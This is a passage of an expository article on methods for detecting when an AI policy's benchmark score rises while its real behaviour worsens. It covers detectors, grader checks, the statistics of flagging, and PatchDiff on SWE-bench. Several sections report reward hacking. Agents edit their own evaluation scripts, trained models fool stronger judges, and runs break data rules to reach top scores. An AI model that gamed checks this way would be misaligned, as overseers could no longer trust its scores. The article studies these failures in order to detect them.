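Comparing the policies in the same situations ensures that any difference comes from the policies themselves. If the unknown policy has stopped its car on a ramp, the trusted policy has to choose an action for that stopped car. But the trusted policy may never have reached such a situation on its own, so people who checked its ordinary driving may know little about how good that action is. The procedure also doesn't show what would have happened if the trusted policy had been driving from the start, so it can't replace running both policies.

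Pan and colleagues measured the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives about 50%, and ranking every problematic policy above every acceptable one gives 100%.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
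|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

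Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Mean Hellinger distance reached 88.9% on the bottleneck task but only 55.4% when the reward replaced commute time with speed. In that second task, larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp, so a detector can do little better than chance even when the misbehaviour is obvious to a person watching. The range did much better than the mean in the epidemic simulation, perhaps because the harmful policies differed sharply from the trusted one at only a few moments. An evaluator would have to know this pattern in advance to choose the right detector.

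The samples are also tiny. The bottleneck task had nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs, so 88.9% means the detector ordered 24 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score at whichever threshold gives the best result. F-1 combines precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) and recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). All three detectors reached 0.824 on the merging task with wrong weights. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1.

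Polynomaly therefore gives limited evidence that distance from a trusted policy can sometimes help find bad policies. It evaluates whole policies without using their benchmark scores, so it doesn't test which individual inputs an evaluator should flag.

### Large improvements and small harmful changes

A policy can move far from a trusted one because it has improved. A LessWrong post from August 2026, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, tested this with a small language model that played Wordle, where players have six turns to guess a secret word. The author used a flawed score that valued yellow tiles (correct letter, wrong place) more than green ones (correct letter, correct place), and a separate measure of real performance that gave more credit for solving the word in fewer turns.

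The author tried seven times to use reinforcement learning to make the model exploit the flawed score, but each attempt failed. The author then trained exploiting policies on examples from a scripted player that chased yellow tiles. To measure how far each new policy was from an ordinary one, the author took 2,000 games played by the ordinary policy and weighted each by how likely the new policy was to make the same guesses. The effective sample size is roughly the share of these games that still count after weighting, so a value near zero means the new policy plays very differently. The author decided in advance to treat anything below 0.05 as unreliable.

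| Policy | Real performance | Effective sample size | Guesses the ordinary policy would almost never make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly changed | About the same | 0.64 | 5% |
| Improved | Much better | 0.03 | 1% |
| Degraded | Worse | 0.12 | 12% |
| Three exploiting policies | Worse | 0.00 | 15–16% |

An alarm at 0.05 would catch all three exploiting policies, but it would also flag the improved policy and miss the degraded one. The author then used six statistics from the logs to compare one exploiting policy with a benign policy at a similar distance from the ordinary one. Some statistics separated the two policies perfectly, but none passed the test for detecting exploitation specifically, which the author had also set in advance. To pass, a statistic had to track the gap between the flawed score and real performance clearly more closely than it tracked distance from the ordinary policy.

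The share of unfamiliar guesses looks more promising because it is low for both benign policies and higher for all the harmful ones. However, the author didn't test a benign policy with unusual preferences or an exploiting policy that used only familiar words. Either could be an exception to the pattern, which comes from one small model, one flawed score and one random seed. An evaluator could reasonably use the share to decide which policies to examine first, but it wouldn't show whether the behavioural gap is positive or negative.

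A system can also behave harmfully while staying close to the reference policy. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers who train language models on human feedback commonly track the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model and an earlier reference version. The survey warns that a model can learn to exploit a rare feature, such as a flattering tone, with little effect on the total divergence. A threshold low enough to detect this change would probably also flag many harmless changes.

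Averaging behaviour over many situations can hide even a large change. Suppose a hotel charges $100 a night in winter and $200 in summer, and both seasons are equally long. A policy that swaps the two prices has the same overall mix of prices, but it will lose guests in winter and undercharge in summer.

*When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) reports a less extreme version of this problem in a hotel-pricing simulator. The benchmark policy was a fixed set of pricing rules, treated as a reference and not as the best possible policy. Automatic editors received summaries of how another policy's prices differed from the benchmark's, and edited the other policy's price table to reduce the difference. The editors saw neither the benchmark policy's individual decisions nor any revenue figures.

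Zhu and Chang measured distance by summing the absolute differences between the shares of each price, giving a value from 0 to 2. They calculated it for all simulated episodes pooled and for each episode separately. They also compared what the edited policy would charge with what the benchmark policy charged in the situations the benchmark policy reached. The Polynomaly procedure does the opposite, querying the trusted policy in situations the unknown policy reached.

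| Policy | Pooled distance | Average distance per episode | Distance in the benchmark policy's situations | Revenue per available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 108.75 |
| Starting policy | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 102.75 |
| Edited by a language model | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 | 108.47 |
| Edited by tree search | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 | 98.91 |
| Edited by guided search with a larger budget | 0.074 | 0.746 | 0.422 | 99.70 |

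Tree search, which tries many sequences of edits and keeps the most promising, matched the benchmark policy's overall prices better than the language model did. However, its prices within individual episodes were further off, and it earned less than the unedited starting policy. A guided search with about five times the budget matched the overall prices even more closely but earned almost as little as tree search. The language model's version earned nearly as much as the benchmark policy, although it was slightly further from the benchmark policy than the starting policy was in the situations the benchmark policy encountered.

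These results come from one simulator, one benchmark policy and a single main run of the language model. The editors were also trying to reduce the distance, which made it more likely to become misleading. A benchmark's candidate usually hasn't been trained to resemble the reference policy. Still, the study shows that neither a small pooled distance nor a close match in the reference policy's own situations is enough to conclude that a policy behaves well.

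### Measuring outcomes

In the hotel study, a difference in revenue can be judged as better or worse because more revenue is better for the hotel. Such outcomes are often the most natural measure of behaviour, but they have to be detailed enough to reveal the harm. In the Wordle experiment, one exploiting policy chased yellow tiles in the early turns and then solved the word. It solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53% for the policy it came from, so an evaluator who only counted solved games would have called it an improvement. But it took more turns on average, and its graded performance fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

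Both policies played 200 games with the same secret words, so we can roughly compare them word by word. The exploiting policy got a higher flawed score on 83% of the words and performed worse on 35%, so it must have scored higher while performing worse on at least 18%. Some of these reversals may be due to luck, because each comparison uses only one game per policy and the exploiting policy performed better on about 36% of the words.

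The candidate must also be unable to tamper with the outcome measure. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) studied agents that could edit the code for training and testing machine-learning models, including the script that reported the test result. The researchers recalculated the result with a clean copy of the scoring code and compared it with what the agent's version reported. In half of the episodes, agents built on two small open models changed the evaluation code without being told to. This count includes any edit to the evaluation script, so it doesn't show that the agents intended to cheat. When the researchers scored the episodes with protected code, the changes no longer affected the result.

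The two results sometimes disagreed even without tampering. When the agent made no changes, they disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and in 4 of 120 with the other. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these cases inconclusive. An evaluator can run a similar control to learn how often the behavioural measure differs from the score for reasons unrelated to behaviour.

The protected measurement added about 25–31% to the median running time for ordinary agents. It guards against altered scoring code but otherwise applies the same metric to the same test data. Scripted attackers that could read the test data during training did so in every episode, even when the scoring code was protected. Recalculating the score with unaltered code would produce the same high result, although the model might do much worse on new data. Both scores would then contain the same error, so comparing them would not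 reveal it.

### Using a stronger grader

Many tasks, such as giving clear medical advice, have no outcome that a program can measure. For these, an evaluator can ask a stronger AI model to judge both policies' responses. *Rubric Dropout* used such a grader to check a language model during training. The training judge was GPT-4o mini, and the stronger "gold" judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different developer. The gold judge costs 20 times as much for the same amount of input, so the researchers could afford it only for periodic checks.

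On difficult medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. If the version from step 240 were the reference policy and a later version the candidate, the average score gap would be positive and the average behavioural gap negative. By step 600, the training judge accepted 41.5% of the criteria when the gold judge rejected them, and the reverse happened on 2.5%.

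The researchers say that the gold judge is not ground truth, and they draw conclusions from the direction of the curves rather than the size of the gap between them. Like the scorer's errors, the judge's bias cancels in the subtraction if it affects both policies equally, but it may not cancel if it favours a particular kind of answer.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, describes models that were trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The models learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger gold judge, and they reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. The review also reports that the balanced accuracy of 18 AI judges ranged from about 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that an answer meets and its accuracy on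 criteria that the answer fails, so guessing gives 50%. An evaluator should therefore check a grader against human judgements on similar answers before relying on it.

A stronger grader also needs different instructions from the scorer's. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a medical model before and after training with a strong judge. Judges that used the list of criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges of the same class that assessed the whole answer without the list preferred the original model on 78.4%. The criteria rewarded completeness but didn't sufficiently penalise long-windedness, factual errors and irrelevant material.

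If both percentages cover the same prompts, the judges reached opposite verdicts on at least 64.2% of them. Each of those prompts would be a reversal if the original model were the reference policy. This is unusually direct evidence that an input-by-input comparison can reveal a flaw in a set of criteria, though the study didn't flag the prompts or have people review them. It also shows that replacing the judge but keeping its criteria would have hidden the problem.

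### New tests and human reviewers

New tests of a computer program can provide evidence that the benchmark's own tests lack. PatchDiff, for example, generates tests on which two code patches behave differently. A difference in output doesn't show which output is correct, so someone still has to determine that from the requirements or by asking a person who knows the software.

Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a confusing explanation or a patch that will be hard to maintain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has asked software maintainers to review agents' patches for this reason. To keep the review independent, the evaluator should hide the scores and which policy produced each result, and present the results in random order. Reviewers should also be able to say that the results are equally good or that they can't tell, because forcing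 a choice would create behavioural gaps where none exist.

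## Running both policies and deciding which inputs to flag

A comparison is informative only if both policies ran the same task under the same conditions. If one had more memory or was scored with an older version of the scorer, the two gaps partly reflect that difference instead of the policies.

### Matching the conditions

Both policies should receive the same input and start from the same environment state. They should also have the same tools, time limit, token budget (how much text a language model may process), scorer version and supporting software.

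Even the input can differ without anyone noticing. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) audited benchmarks for root cause analysis, in which a program examines measurements from a failing web application and ranks the possible causes. For an application called Sock Shop, every case came with a full table of more than 400 columns and a reduced table of about 60. The documentation matched the reduced table, but the released software read the full one. A method called BARO scored 0.960 with the reduced table and 0.576 with the full one. An evaluator who accidentally gave different tables to two copies of the same program could therefore find a score gap of 0.38 between them.

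The full table lowered some scores more than others. With the reduced table, a method called CIRCA ranked the true cause first 31.5 percentage points more often than another method, RCD, but with the full table, RCD led by 9.6 points.

Software can also fail without an error message. One method in the audit called a function that a newer version of a library had removed. Its code caught the error and returned the table's columns in their original order as if that were a ranking. This happened in all 30 test cases with the newer library and in none with the older one. Hu and colleagues recommend checking whether a method's ranking repeats the column order.

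Scorer versions matter because developers keep repairing their benchmarks. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. The repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed their order. That stable order is reassuring for a leaderboard that scores every agent on the same version, but an evaluator who takes the candidate's score from one version and the reference policy's from another could mistake the effect of the repairs for a difference between the policies.

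Computing resources can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench tasks with six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes and made no clear difference to the success rate. Beyond that, they let the model use methods that need a lot of memory.

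Even identical resource limits can favour one policy's method. On one task, some models install a large set of data-analysis libraries and run out of memory under a tight limit, while others write the mathematics from scratch. The developers of Terminal-Bench chose the limits for version 4.0 by running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then looking for a setting that didn't affect the results. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect. Alternating the two policies' runs over the same hours should spread this effect evenly between them.

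An evaluator should decide in advance which differences belong to the policies themselves and hold everything else fixed. A coding agent's way of managing its context may be part of what the evaluator wants to test, and a person has no token budget. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that conflict with a program already running on the same machine. Every run of a task began in a fresh environment with the same request, resources, time limit and graders, but each agent kept its own context management and tool loop.

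The evaluator also needs a rule for runs that fail. Xie and colleagues excluded runs in which the environment didn't start or a grader didn't finish. A crash that the policy caused should count against it. The choice of rule can change a score considerably. Hu and colleagues could reproduce one method's published accuracy of 0.66 only by leaving out 17 of the 90 cases because the method had crashed on them. Counting those cases as wrong gave 0.533.

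### Whole episodes or shared states

In a task with many steps, even two runs of the same policy soon face different situations. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that runs of the same coding agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text. An evaluator can run both policies through the whole task from the same start, or check what the reference policy would do in situations the candidate reached.

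Whole episodes are the natural choice for flagging because the benchmark usually scores the whole task and because they include every consequence of a policy's early choices. In a simulator, the evaluator can give both policies the same random seed, which determines the simulator's chance events.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) tested seed pairing in a simulated economy with and without a basic income, using 22 seeds. The basic income changed a standard measure of inequality by an estimated −0.039. With paired seeds, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as unrelated widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Pairing helps when seeds that produce high results for one policy also tend to produce high results for the other. If the relationship is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

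Fixing the seed may not remove all variation in results. Bjarnason and colleagues saw results vary even at temperature 0, where a language model should in theory always give the same output.

Comparing policies in the same states can show where they choose different actions. The Polynomaly detectors do this by querying the trusted policy in the states the candidate visits, but the trusted policy has to continue from there to the end to show the outcome of its choice. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) describes one way to restore an earlier state, by resetting the environment and replaying the original actions. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) similarly reuses a search agent's logged steps so that everything before the change is identical.

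Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, replayed 1,864 agent runs up to each step except the last, inserted a correction and let the agent continue to the end, which produced about 82,000 new endings. In one version, a stronger model wrote the next action. This comes close to querying a reference policy in the candidate's situations, except that the original agent took over again after one action.

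In runs that had already succeeded, corrections at a random step lowered the score by up to 0.14 on average with one model and 0.32 with another. Some of the drop may be due to luck, because an agent that succeeded once can fail on a second attempt without interference. An evaluator who branches off from the candidate's run should therefore also let the candidate continue several times from the same state, and compare the reference policy's endings with those rather than with the original ending.

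Shared states are less suitable for measuring the score gap. The reference policy inherits the candidate's progress and mistakes, so its final score partly reflects what the candidate did. Replay is also impossible when the task involves a live website or a person who remembers the first attempt. Most evaluators will do better by flagging inputs using whole episodes and then using shared states to examine the flagged ones.

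### The flagging rule

Let Δs(x) and Δb(x) be the score gap and behavioural gap on input x, each averaged over the available runs. The evaluator flags x as a reversal if

Δs(x) × Δb(x) < 0, |Δs(x)| ≥ τₛ and |Δb(x)| ≥ τ_b

where τₛ is the minimum score gap and τ_b the minimum behavioural gap. The minimum score gap excludes differences that come from small amounts of partial credit or from chance. The minimum behavioural gap excludes differences too small for reviewers to agree on or for users to care about.

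Suppose the minimum gaps between the candidate and the reference are 10 points for the score and 1 point for behaviour, which is rated on a five-point scale. The rule flags an input if the candidate scores 15 points higher and its behaviour is rated 2 points lower. It doesn't flag an input with gaps of +15 and −0.5, where the behaviour gap is too small, or one with +4 and −2, where the score gap is too small. A single minimum for the product of the gaps wouldn't work as well, because a huge difference in score could make up for a negligible difference in behaviour.

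Each minimum should be at least as large as the smallest difference that matters in practice, and large enough that chance rarely produces a difference of that size. To estimate the effect of chance, an evaluator can run the reference policy twice on every input and treat the second set of runs as the candidate's. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, comparing two samples from the same model. Any reversal in the test is a false flag, so the evaluator can raise the minimums until few remain. This doesn't remove false flags caused by the reference policy's consistent mistakes, which appear in both sets of runs.

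### When to flag score ties

A separate rule covers score ties. The evaluator flags x as a tie if

|Δs(x)| < τₛ and |Δb(x)| ≥ τ_tie

where τ_tie is at least as large as τ_b. This rule is essential when the reference is an accepted solution that passes by construction. No candidate can outscore it, so reversals reveal only good work that the scorer rejected, and only the tie rule will flag a bad solution that passes.

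Ties also matter for any other scorer that gives only a pass or a fail. Suppose two policies each do the task well half the time, the behavioural measure is always right, and the scorer gives the wrong mark at random 10% of the time. With one run of each policy, a reversal requires one good run, one bad run and two wrong marks, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.5%. A score tie between a good and a bad run requires exactly one wrong mark, which has a probability of 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. These ties are therefore 18 times as common as reversals.

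The scorer may also ignore something important. In 44.5% of the runs that Xie and colleagues studied, the agent completed its task but the program that was already running failed its health check. A scorer that looked only at the requested task would give these runs the same mark as runs that left the other program alone, but the separate health check would reveal the difference in behaviour.

### How often chance produces a reversal

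Even large score gaps can be due to luck. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports three runs of the same expense-reimbursement task. In the first run, Qwen scored 0.80 and Gemini scored 0.10. In the third, Qwen scored 0.10 and Gemini scored 0.70. An evaluator who saw only one of these runs could conclude that either model was far better, depending on the run.

This kind of variation affects many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They estimate that in five attempts, one agent would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. The agent would therefore succeed on some attempts and fail on others for 37.4% of the tasks.

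A simple calculation shows what this does to the flagging rule. Two identical policies each succeed half the time. The evaluator takes the score from one run of each policy and the behavioural measure from another. The candidate has a higher score with probability 0.25, a lower score with probability 0.25, and the same score otherwise. The behavioural gap has the same probabilities and is independent of the score gap. Chance alone therefore produces a reversal on

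2 × (0.25)² = 12.5%

of inputs. In a benchmark with 500 inputs, that would be about 63 reversals, even though the policies are identical and the scorer is perfect.

More runs make the problem worse unless the evaluator also sets minimum gaps, because averages over several runs are less likely to tie exactly.

| Runs per policy for each measure | Minimum for both gaps | Inputs with a false reversal | Expected number in 500 inputs |
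|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 12.5% | 63 |
| 10 | None | 34% | 170 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.5% | 17 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.09% | 0.4 |

With ten runs, a score gap of at least 0.5 in the candidate's favour means the candidate had at least five more successes than the reference policy. The probability of this is 2.07%, the same as getting at least 15 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. A reversal requires a gap this large in each direction, so its probability is 2 × (0.0207)² = 0.09%.

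The low figure applies only when both true gaps are zero. If the candidate behaves much worse but the true score gap is zero, the behavioural gap will almost always reach its minimum. The probability of a false reversal is then about 2%, although the input is worth checking as a score tie anyway. Chance triggers the tie rule more often because only one gap has to be large. For two identical policies, the rule would flag 25% of inputs with single runs and about 4% with ten runs and a minimum gap of 0.5.

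High minimums also make the rule miss real reversals. Suppose the candidate passes 75% of the time and the reference policy 25%, but the candidate behaves well only 25% of the time and the reference policy 75%. With ten separate runs for each measure, the rule flags this input only about 38% of the time. If the rates are 90% and 10% instead of 75% and 25%, it flags the input about 98% of the time.

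Taking both measures from the same runs removes much of this noise. A lucky success raises both the score and the behavioural measure, so it moves the two gaps in the same direction. If the scorer and the behavioural measure agree about every run, the gaps are equal and chance can't create a reversal. With the scorer that was wrong 10% of the time, single runs would produce reversals on 0.5% of inputs instead of 12.5%, and all of them would come from the scoring errors that the evaluator wants to find. Sharing runs also halves the number needed per input, from 40 to 20 when each measure needs ten runs per policy.

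### Statistics for the whole benchmark

An evaluator may also want to know whether the candidate scores higher on average but behaves worse on average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the differences on individual questions. If dᵢ is the gap on input i, d̄ the average gap and n the number of inputs, the paired standard error is

SE = √( Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

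and an approximate 95% confidence interval is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE. The interval is narrower than one based on two separate averages if both policies tend to find the same inputs difficult, because that shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction. The evaluator can calculate an interval for the score gap and another for the behavioural gap.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between repeated answers to the same question from the variation between questions. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has only 164 questions. At 50% accuracy, two models' scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant, or about 8 if the scores are paired by question. Pairing the scores and averaging many answers to each question lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. A flag is about one input, so only the variation between repeated answers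 affects it. A claim about how often the scorer goes wrong on similar tasks also depends on which inputs the benchmark includes, and collecting more answers to each one can't reduce that uncertainty.

Related inputs provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. In DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that treats the questions as unrelated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for this with a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples of whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, and measures how much the result changes. An audit of the driving benchmark NAVSIM also uses a clustered bootstrap. Flags can be related too, so 20 flags on tasks that share a customer database may all come from one fault.

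McNemar's test is an alternative when scores are only pass or fail. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether changes that make a language model cheaper to run have also made it less accurate. The test ignores inputs that both versions pass or both fail. If the versions are equally accurate, each should pass about half of the remaining inputs. The exact test calculates the probability that fair coin flips would produce an imbalance at least as large as the one observed.

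The same calculation can show whether reversals tend to favour one policy. If the policies are about equally good and the errors are random, the candidate should have the higher score in about half of the reversals. Under these assumptions, the probability that it has the higher score in at least 14 of 16 reversals is only 0.2%. Such a result suggests that one of the measurements is systematically biased, even if no single input is conclusive. The calculation holds only if the 16 inputs are unrelated.

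Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping inputs whose result rarely changes, which saves money without weakening their test. But an evaluator looking for score ties should keep those inputs. If both policies always pass, the input may be easy, or the scorer may be unable to tell good work from bad.

### Testing many inputs

An evaluator can calculate a p-value for each input, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real gap. A reversal requires two real gaps, so its p-value is the larger of the two gaps' one-sided p-values. If the evaluator tests 500 inputs and flags every input with a p-value below 5%, chance alone could produce up to 25 flags on average.

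The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a 5% threshold becomes 0.01% for 500 inputs. This makes even one false flag unlikely but misses many real reversals. Hu and colleagues found that 7 of 23 pairs of published root-cause methods reversed their overall order on at least one application or traffic scenario. The confidence interval for the reversed difference excluded zero in two of those pairs, and in only one after a Bonferroni correction.

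Since a flag only leads to a review, a few false ones are usually acceptable. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits their expected share instead. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position k, that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q / m

where m is the number of inputs and q is the acceptable share of false flags. The evaluator then flags the first k inputs. With 100 inputs and q = 10%, the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011 and 0.0027, and all later ones are above their limits, the procedure flags three inputs. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and under some forms of positive dependence.

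Ten runs often aren't enough for this. A gap of exactly 0.5 between policies that succeed half the time has a p-value of about 2.1%. With 500 inputs and q = 10%, the procedure would accept such a result only if at least 104 inputs had p-values that small. It usually takes less compute to use the first set of runs to find promising inputs and then do more runs on those.

### Confirming flags with fresh runs

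The largest gaps in the first set of runs will usually shrink when the evaluator repeats the runs. A large gap can come from a real difference, luck or both, and choosing the largest gaps favors inputs where luck widened the gap. If two identical policies succeed half the time and each runs ten times on each of 500 inputs, the candidate would lead by at least 0.6 in success rate on about three inputs, but its expected lead on new runs of those inputs is zero.

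When some gaps are real, they shrink only part of the way. If the true gaps and the noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected gap on a rerun is

observed gap × V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

where V_true is the variance of the true gaps across inputs and V_noise is the variance caused by luck. If the two are equal, an observed gap of 0.6 shrinks to 0.3 on average.

Some extreme results have a cause other than luck. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six pairings of a coding agent and a language model 52 times each on the same machine-learning task. Comparing pairings on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time, so luck mattered a great deal. But 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, and these included the seven highest scores. An evaluator who dismissed the highest scores as lucky outliers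 would have missed the rule-breaking.

Fresh runs can also fail to reproduce rare misbehaviour. If a policy breaks the rules in 10 of 312 runs, there is a 72% chance that ten new runs will contain no violation. A failed confirmation shows that the gap is not typical of the policy, but the evaluator should still read the original transcript to see whether the scorer rewarded something it shouldn't have.

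Only the fresh runs should count toward confirming a typical gap. Averaging them with the first set would bring back the luck that made the input stand out.

### The procedure for running and flagging

1. Decide which software and tools belong to each policy. Fix the input format, starting state, resource limits, scorer version and treatment of failed runs for both.
2. Use whole episodes to calculate the gaps, with shared random seeds where the simulator allows it.
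3. Run the reference policy against itself, and use the results to set τₛ, τ_b and τ_tie before comparing it with the candidate.
4. Run both policies several times on every input, alternating between them and starting each run in a fresh environment.
5. Score every run, have reviewers judge the same runs blind, and apply the rules for reversals and score ties.
6. Group related inputs, check whether the reversals tend to favour one policy, and choose which flags to confirm according to the budget and the acceptable share of false ones.
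7. Run both policies again on the chosen inputs and apply the same minimums to the fresh runs alone. Send confirmed flags for review, along with any original transcript that shows a possible scoring error.

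## Coding agents compared with developers' own fixes

Some studies compare coding agents' solutions with reference solutions that developers have already accepted. The reference solutions always pass the benchmark's tests, so most of the evidence comes from cases where the agent's solution also passes and someone has to work out which of the two is better.

### The benchmark and its reference

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers later resolved. An agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, and the rest check that everything else still works. The patch has to pass every test.

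The reference is the patch the developers accepted. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, so the score gap is 0 when the agent passes and −1 when it fails.

The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so an agent can break another part of the program and still pass.

### How PatchDiff finds differences

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied the 877 patches from three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) that had passed SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all the tests in each project. After excluding coding-style tests and unreliable tests, they found that 68 of the patches failed a test that the developers' patch passed.

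Even a project's full test suite doesn't cover everything, so they built PatchDiff to write new tests for each pair of patches. It works in five steps, followed by a review by hand:

1. Choose target functions. PatchDiff runs the project's tests and records which functions call which. It looks for functions that the developers' tests call directly and that either contain changed code or lead to it. It keeps up to ten, preferring those closest to the change.
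2. Generate tests. A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives both patches, one target function and the surrounding code. It writes tests that should pass under one patch and fail under the other, with ten attempts per function.
3. Repair tests. If an attempt doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model gets up to two chances to correct it.
4. Discard tests that reach the changed code without going through a target function, since developers may have no clear expectations about what should happen there.
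5. Run each remaining test 20 times under each patch. PatchDiff keeps a test if it passes all 20 times under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the last rule is asymmetric, because a test must pass every run under one patch but need fail only once under the other. Suppose a test fails at random 1% of the time under both patches. It passes 20 times in a row with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so PatchDiff would keep it with probability 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 ≈ 30%. Requiring repeated failures would remove most such tests, but it would also miss patches that do fail only occasionally.

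PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches. Wu and colleagues worked out how these overlap with the patches that failed the full developer tests:

| | PatchDiff found a difference | PatchDiff found no difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the full developer tests | 45 | 23 | 68 |
| Passed the full developer tests | 215 | 594 | 809 |
| Total | 260 | 617 | 877 |

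The two methods complement each other because the developers' tests reflect what the program should do, while PatchDiff searches for inputs on which the two patches differ. The 594 patches in neither group may still be wrong in ways that no test revealed.

### A score tie in SymPy

One of the 877 patches fixed a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy's Point2D object, which represents a point in the plane, should reject imaginary coordinates, but it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2) when a user turned off automatic evaluation. The check used a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, this function returned a value that Python treats as true for any number, so every coordinate failed the check.

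The developers changed the check so that it rejects a coordinate only if its imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Both patches made (1, 2) work again and passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff then generated a test with the point (i, 1), where i is the imaginary unit.

| With evaluation off | Correct result | Developers' patch | CodeStory's patch |
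|---|---|---|---|
| Point (1, 2) | Accept | Accepts | Accepts |
| Point (i, 1) | Reject | Rejects | Accepts |
| Benchmark's tests | | Pass | Pass |

CodeStory's patch gets the same score as the developers' fix but behaves worse, because it allows an invalid point. A reviewer can tell this from the new test only if they know that SymPy should reject imaginary coordinates.

### What the reviewers could decide

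Wang and colleagues reviewed a sample of 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand. One author read the issue, both patches and the test results, and discussed unclear cases with a second author.

| Verdict | Patches | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 | 11 broke something that had worked, 6 fixed only part of the problem, 3 made unrelated changes, 2 contained plain coding errors |
| Correct | 4 | In 2 cases the developers' patch included a change the issue didn't need, and in 2 the generated test used an invalid input |
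| Uncertain | 51 | The issue and the project didn't settle which behaviour was right |

Most of the differences therefore didn't clearly favor either the agent's patch or the developers'. One unclear case involved a bug that kept users of the plotting library Matplotlib from saving certain figures to a file. The agent's patch saved a figure without its canvas (the object that draws it), so the figure had no canvas when it was loaded again. With the developers' patch, the canvas was available after loading. The only requirement in the issue was that saving work, so the reviewers couldn't say whether the agent's patch was wrong.

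An evaluator who assumed that every difference from the developers' patch was a mistake would have counted all 77 as incorrect, more than three times the number the reviewers could confirm. The same assumption can distort a leaderboard. LearnByInteract passed 7.2 percentage points more tasks than OpenHands. Removing every patch that PatchDiff flagged would cut that lead to 2.2 points, but it would remove correct and uncertain patches along with the incorrect ones.

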